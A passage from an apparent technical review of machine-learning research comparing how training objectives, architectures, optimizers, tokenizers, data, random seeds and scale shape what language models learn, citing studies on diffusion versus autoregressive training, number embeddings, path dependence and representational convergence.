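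In three of the four tasks, no token order makes the problem easy, so reversing the examples wouldn't fix it. These tasks are therefore stronger evidence that the objective matters than the path-finding task is, but the effect is milder. Models trained with next-token prediction learn them poorly rather than failing completely, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more training data.

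### Repeated training on limited text

Developers may run short of new text before they run short of computing power, and would then have to train on the same text many times. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 autoregressive and 100 masked diffusion models on between 25 and 100 million tokens of web text. After a single pass through 100 million tokens, the autoregressive model had a far lower loss than the diffusion model (7.07 against 10.65). The best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50 passes, but the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500.

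Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same reversal and attributed it to predicting in any order, diffusion's greater computation per passage, and the variety that random masking adds to the data. Random masking damages a passage differently on each pass, which makes the passage harder to memorise. If random masking is the main reason for the reversal, an autoregressive model should benefit from it too.

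Early tests disagreed on whether masking the input was enough to bring autoregressive models close to diffusion models. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that hiding part of the input from autoregressive models didn't improve their loss, but training them on 16 different token orders did, and brought them close to the diffusion models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that masking was enough. Its models had 0.6 billion parameters and were trained on 3 billion tokens for up to 120 passes. An autoregressive model that predicted the next token from randomly masked input had nearly the same loss curve as a full diffusion model, and both averaged about 48% on six benchmarks, against 46.8% for ordinary autoregressive training.

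The amount of masking may explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues drew a new masking rate between 0 and 1 for each passage, as diffusion training does. They found that a fixed rate of 10% was too low to prevent overfitting, in which a network improves on its training text but gets worse on new text. But Prabhudesai and colleagues tried several masking levels, and their models were smaller and were trained on much less text, so other differences could matter too.

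Gao and colleagues also tried two standard remedies for overfitting that don't mask the input. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the autoregressive model's average to 51.3%. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, raised it to 50.0%. Both results were better than the diffusion model's, so the autoregressive models in the earlier comparisons may have had too little protection against overfitting.

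Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* by increasing weight decay for both methods. The table gives the loss on new text for models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens.

| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual setting | 3.88 | 3.60 | Diffusion lower by 0.28 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 | Diffusion higher by 0.06 |

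The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the second row doesn't show that diffusion is worse. Xu and colleagues call the two methods comparable at this size and found the same at two others. Most of diffusion's advantage therefore came from the weak weight decay in the autoregressive runs. The objective and the optimizer interact, since the effect of changing the objective depends on an optimizer setting.

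The result fits Shah's claim that simple objectives produce roughly similar models from the same data, but only when the models are compared by average loss. Two models with equal losses on ordinary text can still differ on reverse questions, which make up very little of that text.

Masking provided a small further benefit. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models with strong weight decay, using each passage both intact and with random tokens hidden, and added the two next-token losses. This left the architecture and the way the model generates text unchanged, but each step required more computation. The loss fell by about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. They estimate that for very large models trained on 200 to 400 million unique tokens, masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

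## Keeping objective and data and changing the architecture, tokenizer or optimizer

Stronger weight decay removed most of diffusion's advantage on repeated text without changing the objective or the data. Other parts of the training setup can have similar effects, which are easiest to follow for a small piece of knowledge. For example, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent whole numbers in *Convergent Evolution*.

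### The periodic pattern and the last digit

A language model has an embedding, which is a list of coordinates, for each token in its vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so a language model that uses it has 1,000 number embeddings to examine.

Fu and colleagues put these embeddings in numerical order and looked for periodic patterns with a Fourier transform, which breaks a series into waves of different lengths. In language models, the waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers are especially strong.

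They also tested whether a simple classifier could read off a number's last digit. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates for each of the ten digits and picks the digit with the highest sum. Its score is

score = 100 × (accuracy − 1/10) / (1 − 1/10)

so guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 100. A score of 85.4 means that the classifier got about 87% of last digits right.

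Fu and colleagues prove that a periodic pattern is necessary for the last digit to be readable, but that even a strong one is not sufficient. Other researchers had found periodic patterns and concluded that the models had learned this kind of numerical structure, which doesn't follow from the patterns alone.

Suppose each embedding has a single coordinate, equal to the number's last digit plus random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the classifier will be almost perfect. If the standard deviation is 10, the wave that repeats every 10 numbers will still have more than 25 times the power of neighbouring frequencies, because most of the noise cancels out over 1,000 numbers. But the classifier classifies each number separately, so it will be right only about 14% of the time.

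The periodic pattern appeared in every system that Fu and colleagues examined, including Transformers, state-space models and older word-embedding methods. It even appeared in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

The table gives results for networks with between 230 and 320 million parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages.

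| System | Periodic pattern | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (linear recurrent network) | Yes | 78 |
| Mamba-2 (linear recurrent network) | Yes | 77 |
| LSTM with residual connections | Yes | 39 |
| word2vec (learns from neighbouring words) | Yes | 29 |
| PPMI (computed from counts of words that occur together) | Yes | 27 |
| LSTM | Yes | Chance |
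| Frequency of each number | Yes | Chance |

Next-token prediction produces the periodic pattern, but so does every other method in the table, including word2vec, which has a different objective, and a count of number tokens, which has none. The common factor is the frequency of numbers in the text. Fu and colleagues write that people have broadly taken the pattern as evidence of what models learn through next-token prediction, a natural conclusion for someone who has only looked at models trained that way.

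### What the text contributes

To find out where the readable last digit comes from, Fu and colleagues kept the Transformer and its optimizer the same and changed the text. In some versions, they limited the network to a few numbers at once, or to a short window of text, by restricting which positions could use information from which others. Cutting the text into pieces beforehand would have much the same effect, so these count as changes to the data.

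| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number resampled according to its overall frequency | Chance |

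The periodic pattern was nearly the same in every version. Resampling preserves only how often each number appears, which is enough to produce the pattern but doesn't help the classifier. Swapping preserves realistic runs of numbers but breaks their connection with the surrounding words. When only one number is visible at a time, the network can use the surrounding words but can't compare numbers. Each kind of information contributes to the original score.

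When Fu and colleagues then trained both networks on addition, the one that had seen the original text learned markedly faster than the one that had seen the resampled text. This suggests that the difference in embeddings affects later learning, but resampling also removed everything else a network could have learned about numbers from the text, so the faster learning may not be due to the last digit being readable from the embeddings.

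### What was missing from the LSTM

The plain LSTM was trained on the same text and with the same objective as the Transformer. Its periodic pattern was stronger, but numbers with the same last digit were scattered so widely that the ten groups overlapped.

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 carry forward a running summary of fixed size, as the LSTM does, though they update it by a simpler rule. Their last digits were almost as readable as those of the Transformer, which can look back at every earlier token, so the running summary alone doesn't explain the LSTM's weaker result. The LSTM improved when Fu and colleagues gave it residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer. Its score for the last digit rose from chance to 39, and its score for telling odd numbers from even ones rose to 85, compared with 96 for the Transformer. This one detail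 of the design accounts for much of the difference, so attributing the difference to "the architecture" is too coarse.

The LSTM was also smaller, with 101 million non-embedding parameters to the Transformer's 189 million. Fu and colleagues argue that size wasn't the problem because a 4-layer LSTM did no better or worse than the 12-layer one, but that shows only that making the network smaller changed nothing. The residual connections are better evidence that size wasn't the problem, since they add no weights. Fu and colleagues don't report the networks' losses, so we can't tell whether the plain LSTM found a different way to predict text equally well or was just worse at prediction.

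The three successful architectures also had readable last digits when trained with AdamW, the optimizer used for the LSTM, but the effect of changing the optimizer depended on the architecture.

### The same sums in different tokens

Fu and colleagues also trained Transformers from random weights on addition alone. The tokenizer split numbers into groups of up to three digits, so a nine-digit number took three tokens.

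Under both optimizers tested, networks given numbers of up to nine digits developed clear periodic patterns, and a classifier could read the last digit almost perfectly. With three-digit numbers, the classifier stayed near chance. The periodic patterns differed between optimizers and between random seeds. With AdamW, the network could solve new sums with one seed but not with another.

Longer numbers might help because adding them can require a carry between tokens. In 412,700 + 105,600 = 518,300, the last token of the answer comes from 700 + 600 = 1,300, so the network has to output 300 and carry 1. This token wraps around at 1,000, and since 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10, it helps to arrange the embeddings by remainders after division by those numbers. In the three-digit task, all sums were below 1,000, so nothing wrapped around. The tokens could have been arbitrary names, and nothing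 in the task particularly favored grouping them by last digit.

This comparison changes more than the number of tokens. There are only about 500,000 different three-digit sums of this kind, and each appeared about 1,000 times in training. Fu and colleagues therefore ran a closer test on six-digit addition. One tokenizer split the numbers into groups of three digits, while the other gave most numbers their own token. Only the three-digit grouping led to the periodic pattern and readable last digits. Separate tokens for six-digit numbers still require a much larger vocabulary, so each token appears less often in training.

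All of these networks minimised the log loss on the next token, but what they learned depended on how many digits of a number the tokenizer put in each token.

The number base matters too. When Fu and colleagues wrote the sums in base 15, remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 became readable instead, but in base 16 none did. They suggest this is because 15 is the product of 3 and 5, so the task splits into two independent smaller ones, while 16 can't be split this way.

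### When equal loss hides a difference

Many choices of architecture and optimizer seem unimportant when judged by average loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that replacing a Transformer with a state-space network barely changed how loss on one text related to loss on another. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes optimising a network's architecture for one dataset and then training the network on another. Architecture made very little difference to prediction across seven datasets of language and code, but it mattered much more on algorithmic tasks.

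In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined which pieces of text each network predicted poorly, as well as its average loss. They trained networks of up to 4.5 billion parameters with six optimizers and compared their losses on thousands of batches of new text. At 124 million parameters, training with Muon instead of Adam lowered the loss by about 0.07 on almost every batch, so the improvement was general rather than concentrated in particular batches.

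The result also held for several kinds of attention and for a network half as wide, but not for one a twelfth as wide. It did not hold when the training text changed from web pages to academic papers or code, even with the same optimizer. This supports Mayilvahanan and colleagues' conclusion that data matter more than the rest of the training setup. But every architecture was some form of Transformer, and averaging over a batch can hide differences on individual tokens.

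Networks that make similar predictions may still work differently inside. During training, networks trained with Adam became less similar to those trained with other optimizers in their weights and internal states, even as their patterns of loss became more similar.

Liu, Xie and colleagues had already shown in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) that such internal differences can matter. They trained masked language models on artificial languages with known probabilities, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 for one language. They then tested whether a simple classifier could identify hidden grammatical features of a sentence from the models' internal states.

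| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil later use | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose internal states are the correct probabilities. It minimises the objective perfectly but is the least useful of the three for the new tasks. The ordinary model's usefulness must therefore come partly from how it represents the sentences, which the objective does not determine.

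Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two trained models to the flatness of the minima they reached. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They prove that, under certain conditions, the noise from training on small batches pushes a network towards flatter minima once it has reached the lowest loss. In their experiments, models at flatter minima did better on the new tasks. Accuracy kept improving with further training after the loss had stopped falling, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

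These were simplified languages, and one of the models had been deliberately spoiled. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic test, using ordinary next-token prediction. In standard training, the optimizer averages the slopes from several batches and then updates the weights once. With Nexus, a copy of the network takes a small step after each batch, and the optimizer uses the copy's total movement instead of the average slope. This favours weights at which different kinds of text give similar slopes.

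Two models with 3 billion parameters, the same architecture and the same training text ended up with nearly equal losses.

| Measure | AdamW | AdamW with Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| HumanEval (code) | 43.0% | 47.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8% | 29.6% |
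| Average of eight benchmarks | 37.1% | 40.3% |

The two mathematics benchmarks account for most of the rise in the average. With 1 billion parameters, the pretraining losses were identical at 1.826, and Nexus raised the average by only 1.7 percentage points. So the size of the benefit is uncertain, but abilities can clearly change even when the loss barely does. Muon raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average by 2.3 points while reducing its loss by 0.029, so better prediction could explain that gain.

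Chen and colleagues present Nexus as an optimizer, but it could equally be called a new objective, because they show that it approximately minimises the usual loss minus a bonus for agreement between the gradients from different texts. A researcher who credits "the optimizer" with the result should specify whether that includes the preference for agreement, which could have been written into the loss.

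### Chance and the path of training

Two runs with the same objective and recipe can still produce different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the text are usually random. A finding may therefore depend on these random choices.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training process. If path dependence is high, what a network happens to learn early can determine what it learns later, and small changes to the training procedure can lead to different final models. Training runs with low path dependence produce similar final models, even if they learned things in a different order.

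Path dependence affects when developers can usefully check a model for dangerous properties. If early features persist, a check halfway through training gives some information about the finished model, and an early intervention may have a lasting effect. But another developer who uses nearly the same procedure could get a model with different properties. Low path dependence would make results more consistent between developers, but late changes in a network could invalidate an earlier check.

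Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish consistency over time within a run from consistency between runs. They leave open whether one tends to come at the expense of the other, and which kind occurs in practice. One reader objected that this probably varies between training processes, so developers might be able to choose which kind they get.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained enough language models to study both kinds of consistency. They extended Pythia, a family of openly available models, to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Within each size, the runs used the same architecture, settings and text collection, but different random seeds for the starting weights and the order of the text.

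Most runs ended with similar accuracy. Only two of the fifty were clear outliers, and both had 410 million parameters and sudden spikes in their loss during training. The runs agreed less on individual questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on multiple-choice answers peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. If all four answers to a question were equally popular, 0.5 would mean that two runs gave the same answer 62.5% of the time.

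Weight statistics distinguished the two outliers long before their accuracy fell. But van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict final performance from those statistics until at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps were complete. Results with this method therefore give only weak support for relying on checks halfway through training.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the networks' full next-token probabilities across five of the ten seeds. At first, every network gave all tokens about the same probability, so their predictions were similar but poor. The networks became more alike until about step 256, as they learned how common each token was. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, while learning to use context. After that, the larger networks slowly became more similar again,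 but the smallest ended up about as different from one another as they had been at the start.

The loss kept falling throughout. Networks can all get closer to the training distribution while moving away from one another, because each still makes its own errors. The networks differed most on rare words, and more on nouns and verbs than on words like "the".

For some abilities, the outcome is closer to all or nothing. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that performance across seeds can split into two clusters. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes abilities that appear suddenly in the PolyPythias runs when a network learns the attention pattern a task requires, and chance affects when this happens. A single run that lacks such an ability is therefore poor evidence that its objective or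 architecture prevents it. This is a good reason to train each network several times, as Frydenlund did with 11 runs of each path-finding network.

### Architecture and starting weights

In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the difference between architectures would remain if each began with weights suited to the task instead of random ones. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks to find starting weights that let it learn a new task quickly.

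The study trained 430 small networks of four types: LSTMs, Transformers, convolutional networks (designed for images) and multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of connected layers). In one task, the networks had to recognise 20 handwritten characters after seeing five examples of each. Guessing would give 5% accuracy.

| Architecture | Random starting weights | Meta-learned on all training alphabets | Meta-learned on ancient alphabets only |
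|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

With random weights, the Transformer was far worse than the convolutional network. Meta-learning nearly closed the gap, so a comparison from random weights alone would have overstated the effect of architecture. The gap widened again when meta-learning covered only ancient alphabets, because the convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images still helped with unfamiliar characters. The LSTM did badly in every case.

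Meta-learning almost eliminated the differences between architectures on an easier task, learning simple rules about coloured shapes. A harder task required the networks to work out remainders after division by an unknown number. After meta-learning with divisors from 1 to 20, all the networks did well on those divisors but failed badly on divisors from 21 to 40. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that starting weights can override the influence of architecture in some settings, but that substantial differences between architectures remain on tasks far from those used in meta-learning.

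These networks were tiny compared with language models. The method also learned a step size for each weight, so the starting weights don't fully explain the results. Meta-learned weights are a product of earlier training data, so attributing a result to them instead of the architecture also attributes part of it to those data.

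## Changing the scale and reading agreement among models

Most of the networks in these comparisons were small, because training several versions of a large one costs too much. People may credit a new method for an improvement that came from using a larger model, which was a risk in Vicentino's comparison of story-writing models. A difference can also change with more training, as when diffusion overtook next-token prediction after many passes through the same text. A run may also be too small to reveal a real difference.

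### Differences that small runs hide

Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a scale common in academic research. After careful tuning, most architectures scored about the same on standard benchmarks. Changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 4 percentage points on one of these benchmarks and by up to 9 on a task of finding facts in a document. With that much variation, a true one-point advantage for one architecture would be impossible to detect.

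One of the changes tested was the Canon layer. In an ordinary Transformer, information moves between positions only through attention. A Canon layer also gives each position direct access to the three before it:

h′ₜ = w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the network's internal state at position t, and each coordinate has its own set of learned weights w. These layers had helped a lot on small artificial tasks, but on ordinary text their benefit was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds.

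Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with 64 models of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were Transformers, half with Canon layers. The other 48 were linear recurrent networks from three families, including Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. Nearly all of them trained on 1 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, a collection of web text that its developers filtered for quality and partly rewrote with language models. Allen-Zhu trained each version at its two or three best learning rates, so that better tuning alone wouldn't give the new design an advantage.

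| Transformer size and training text | Average score, ordinary | Average score, with Canon layers | Training text saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 57.7 | 58.9 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 57.7 | 58.7 | 37% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 62.3 | 63.8 | 32% |
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 66.9 | 67.7 | 28% |

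The scores are averages over 13 benchmarks. The last column shows how much less text the Canon models needed to match the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In every row, the worst Canon run had a higher average than the best ordinary run. The Canon models also used a reduced form of position encoding, so the gains are the combined effect of the two changes.

An 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000, so Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with new seeds. MMLU scores also moved by 2 or 3 points between checkpoints of the same run, so the size of any single gain is uncertain. The better evidence that Canon helps is that it did better in all eight comparisons at matching learning rates.

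The gain also appeared at 1.3 billion parameters, so the earlier models weren't too small to show it. They were trained on at most a tenth as much text, and of lower quality. Allen-Zhu argues that better data makes architectural comparisons more meaningful because models learn more skills with the same compute, but can't tell whether the gain appeared here because there was more text or because the text was better. Separating these explanations would require training the same models on a trillion tokens of the older text.

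The quality of the training text affects the scores themselves. Allen-Zhu cites runs by Nvidia in which 8-billion-parameter models averaged 60.1 on ten benchmarks after training on Nemotron-CC, and 53.2 after training on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu. Canon layers added about one point to the same average. Someone comparing two published models that differ in both architecture and text could easily mistake an effect of the text for an effect of the architecture.

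### Credit for the wrong component

The recurrent networks show a real difference in performance, but the explanation for it is doubtful. Gated linear attention, the simplest of the three designs, adds new information to a memory that gradually fades. Gated DeltaNet first checks what the memory already holds and writes only a correction. Allen-Zhu compared improved versions of the two with equal memory and the same division of parameters, and Gated DeltaNet scored up to 1.1 points higher. With Canon layers added to both, their average scores were within 0.3 points of each other at every size, and their training losses were nearly the same.

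In the first comparison, much of the correction step's benefit on these benchmarks may come from making the last few tokens easier to use, which Canon layers do directly. Mamba-2 already contains a component that mixes neighbouring tokens, and *Physics of Language Models* reports that removing this component lowered its performance to about that of gated linear attention. As with the LSTM's residual connections, attributing the difference to the architecture as a whole is too coarse.

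Models with equal average scores can still differ in particular skills. Allen-Zhu gave the models five people's birth years and asked for one of them. Every model got at least 99% right. When 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the statements, the Transformers still got at least 99.5% right, while the recurrent networks got between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, no recurrent network exceeded 73.3%. Yet the recurrent networks with Canon layers mostly matched or beat ordinary Transformers on the standard benchmarks, which depend more on knowledge stored in the weights.

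A harder question required one more step, because the text gave one person's birth year and said that another person was born in the same year. Almost every model was right about a third of the time, which is no better than guessing, and only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50%. A comparison at 3 billion parameters would therefore have found no difference between the architectures, because none of them had learned the skill.

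Comparing architectures doesn't always require larger runs. In the small artificial tasks, networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on many examples of the skill and already differed clearly in how well they learned it. Each run took between a hundredth and a thousandth of the compute of a large one. But these runs measure how readily an architecture learns from suitable examples, and ordinary text may contain few such examples.

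Other differences shrink as the models get larger and the comparisons get fairer. Allen-Zhu cites work by Wen and colleagues on new optimizers that were supposed to save 29–50% of training. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, they saved at most 9% for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

### What size and token count leave unexplained

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in 92 existing language models with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a language model's benchmark score from its number of parameters and training tokens. They then added other features, such as the proportion of code in the training text and the type of position encoding, and measured the average prediction error on language models left out of the fit.

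Many developers don't publish the make-up of their training text, so Liu and colleagues also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt. They used the kinds of text each model produced as a clue to what it was trained on.

| Benchmark | Error when guessing the median score | Error using size and tokens | Error using all selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
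| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| HumanEval (code) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| MMLU, with five examples (knowledge) | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 |

The extra features reduced the error, measured in percentage points, by between 3% and 28% across all the benchmarks. Size and token count accounted for most of the improvement over guessing the median on MMLU, but the extra features mattered more on LAMBADA.

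Most of the influential extra features described the data. Models with more than about 20–25% code in their training text tended to do better on HumanEval and worse on language benchmarks. Architectural choices unrelated to size had minor effects. Liu and colleagues tested two of the data patterns by training 460-million-parameter models on different data mixtures, and the results largely agreed with those patterns.

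These figures don't separate the effect of scale on performance from the effects of everything else. Developers tend to change several things at once, so if newer models have both more training tokens and better text, some of the gain from better text will look like an effect of token count. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that popular designs and data mixtures changed over time, and they don't treat the patterns they found as proof of causes.

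The range of models is also narrow. All 92 were decoder-only Transformers, so the analysis could detect little effect from architecture. It couldn't measure the importance of the objective because the objective wasn't one of the features.

### When every model shows the same pattern

Some findings seem not to depend on scale or architecture, which tempts people to credit them to the objective. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) provide the best-documented case in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined 1,418 checkpoints from models that included Transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. Some of the models were trained on The Pile and others on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

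They asked how well three simple statistics could account for the probability that a model gives to a word. For "Copenhagen" in "The capital of Denmark is Copenhagen", these would be:

- how common "Copenhagen" is in the training text
- how often it follows the four words "capital of Denmark is"
- how close its meaning is to that of the earlier words, as measured by a separate set of word embeddings

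The regression adds them up, with a weight for each:

log q(word) ≈ a + b · log(frequency) + c · log(probability after the last four words) + d · similarity

In all the models, predictions first came to resemble overall word frequencies. They then moved towards the frequencies of word pairs, then of three-word sequences, and so on up to five-word sequences. At their peak early in training, when word frequency had its greatest influence, the three statistics explained between 86% and 98% of the variation. The share then fell, most in the largest models, but stayed above 50%. The "up to 98%" in the paper's abstract therefore describes models early in training.

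Michaelov and colleagues conclude that autoregressive language modelling may be the largest factor behind these phases, and perhaps the decisive one. But every model they tested was autoregressive and learned from largely English text. A pattern that appears in every model can't depend on the particular setting of anything that varied between them, at least within the range tested. It could still depend on anything they shared, which here includes the objective, the language and gradient-based training.

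The text must be part of the explanation. If every word in a language were equally common, word frequency couldn't account for any difference in the words' probabilities, and the first phase would disappear even though the objective stayed the same.

The first phase may not require autoregression either. A network that hasn't yet learned to use context gets its lowest log loss by giving each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. The same is true of a masked diffusion model, which hides words at random and so has to predict common words more often than rare ones. A fair test would be to train such a model on the same text and look for the same phases. The periodic pattern in number embeddings also seemed to come from next-token prediction until Fu and colleagues found it in word2vec and in plain word counts.

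Despite the number of checkpoints, the evidence on architecture comes only from small models and short training runs. The Mamba and RWKV models had 130 and 169 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tokens, a five-hundredth of the amount in most of Allen-Zhu's runs. From step 80 onwards, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher with each other's and with those of a similar Transformer. Differences could still appear in larger models or longer runs.

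### Whether large models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They expected this to happen even among models with different objectives, architectures and kinds of data. If they were right, many findings about representations wouldn't depend on next-token prediction.

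The evidence came from comparing language models with image models on 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, the researchers found the ten others that the image model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. The overlap was greater for more capable models. CKA, which compares the whole pattern of similarities between items, also rose with capability.

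*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that size alone can raise such scores. One reason is width, the number of coordinates in a representation. Even for unrelated representations, CKA tends to rise with the ratio of coordinates to test items, because more coordinates allow more correlations by chance. The neighbour measure is much less affected. Its expected value by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the width.

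Depth also matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have many more chances to get a high score by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They took the score that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceeded as the new zero:

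calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if this is negative

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so the large model's advantage disappears.

On the real models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

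### What still converges

Two later studies questioned whether the agreement is limited to close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that CKA, unlike the neighbour measure, covers the whole set of items and depends on numerical similarities rather than only on which items are related. The paper therefore compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the smallest total length of links. Two models agree if their trees contain the same links, whatever the lengths.

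Across 204 pairs of image and language models, this agreement generally increased with capability, even after calibration. When You and colleagues also required the lengths to match, agreement fell sharply. Less than 6% of it remained at a setting where a 1% mismatch in length reduces a link's weight to about 37%. A stricter test was bound to lower agreement somewhat, but the increase with capability also became weaker.

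In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) doubted that the trees provide much new evidence. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of those that the image and language models shared. The models also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this agreement grew with model size.

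Shi and colleagues also showed that calibration itself can distort a trend. The threshold for CKA depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance scores, which needn't be the ones that match best. In the first LLaMA family, calibrating the best-match score changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, but the comparison included only three sizes, so both correlations are weak evidence. When they compared fixed layers instead, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families they tested, as long as they prepared the representations as Huh and colleagues had. With a different preparation, the trend could reverse. They consider global convergence an open question.

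The number of test items also affects the result. With 256 pictures, image and language models typically shared about 9% of their ten nearest neighbours. With 16,384, they shared less than 1%, because the nearest ten out of so many are much more alike and harder to tell apart from the rest. These figures are about 2 and 14 times what chance would produce, so the agreement is real, but most neighbours don't match.

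Shi and colleagues also studied how the objective might affect this kind of agreement. They simulated pairs of learners that saw examples of the same relationships but had different contrastive objectives, which reward a learner for placing related items close together. With about 17 billion examples, the learners agreed on the complete order of the distances among eight items in 94 of 96 pairs. The distances themselves still differed, even with more data. In this model, the relationships in the data determine the order of the distances, while the objective determines their spacing.

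If image and language models differed only in spacing, suitably stretching one model's distances would reproduce the other's. Shi and colleagues tested this on 136 pairs of real networks and found that stretching removed almost none of the disagreement left after a linear adjustment. Some of their predictions about separately trained networks also failed.

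## Judging credit when the causes interact

Several of these results depended on both the objective and another part of training. For example, whether diffusion had a lower loss than next-token prediction on repeated text depended on weight decay, and how well a diffusion network learned reversed facts depended on how it encoded position. People still ask how much of such a result is due to the objective and how much to everything else. Biologists have long argued over a similar question about genes and environment, and their arguments also apply to training runs.

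### When effects add up

Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, describes two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd, because neither man could have built any of the wall alone.

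For a training run, let y(a, b) be some measured result with architecture a and optimizer b. The effects are additive if

y(a, b) = m + f(a) + g(b)

where m is a constant. Changing the optimizer from b to b′ then changes the result by g(b′) − g(b), whatever the architecture. If someone changes both parts, the total change is the sum of the two separate changes, so each part has a definite share of it. These are shares of a difference between two runs. The constant m belongs to neither part.

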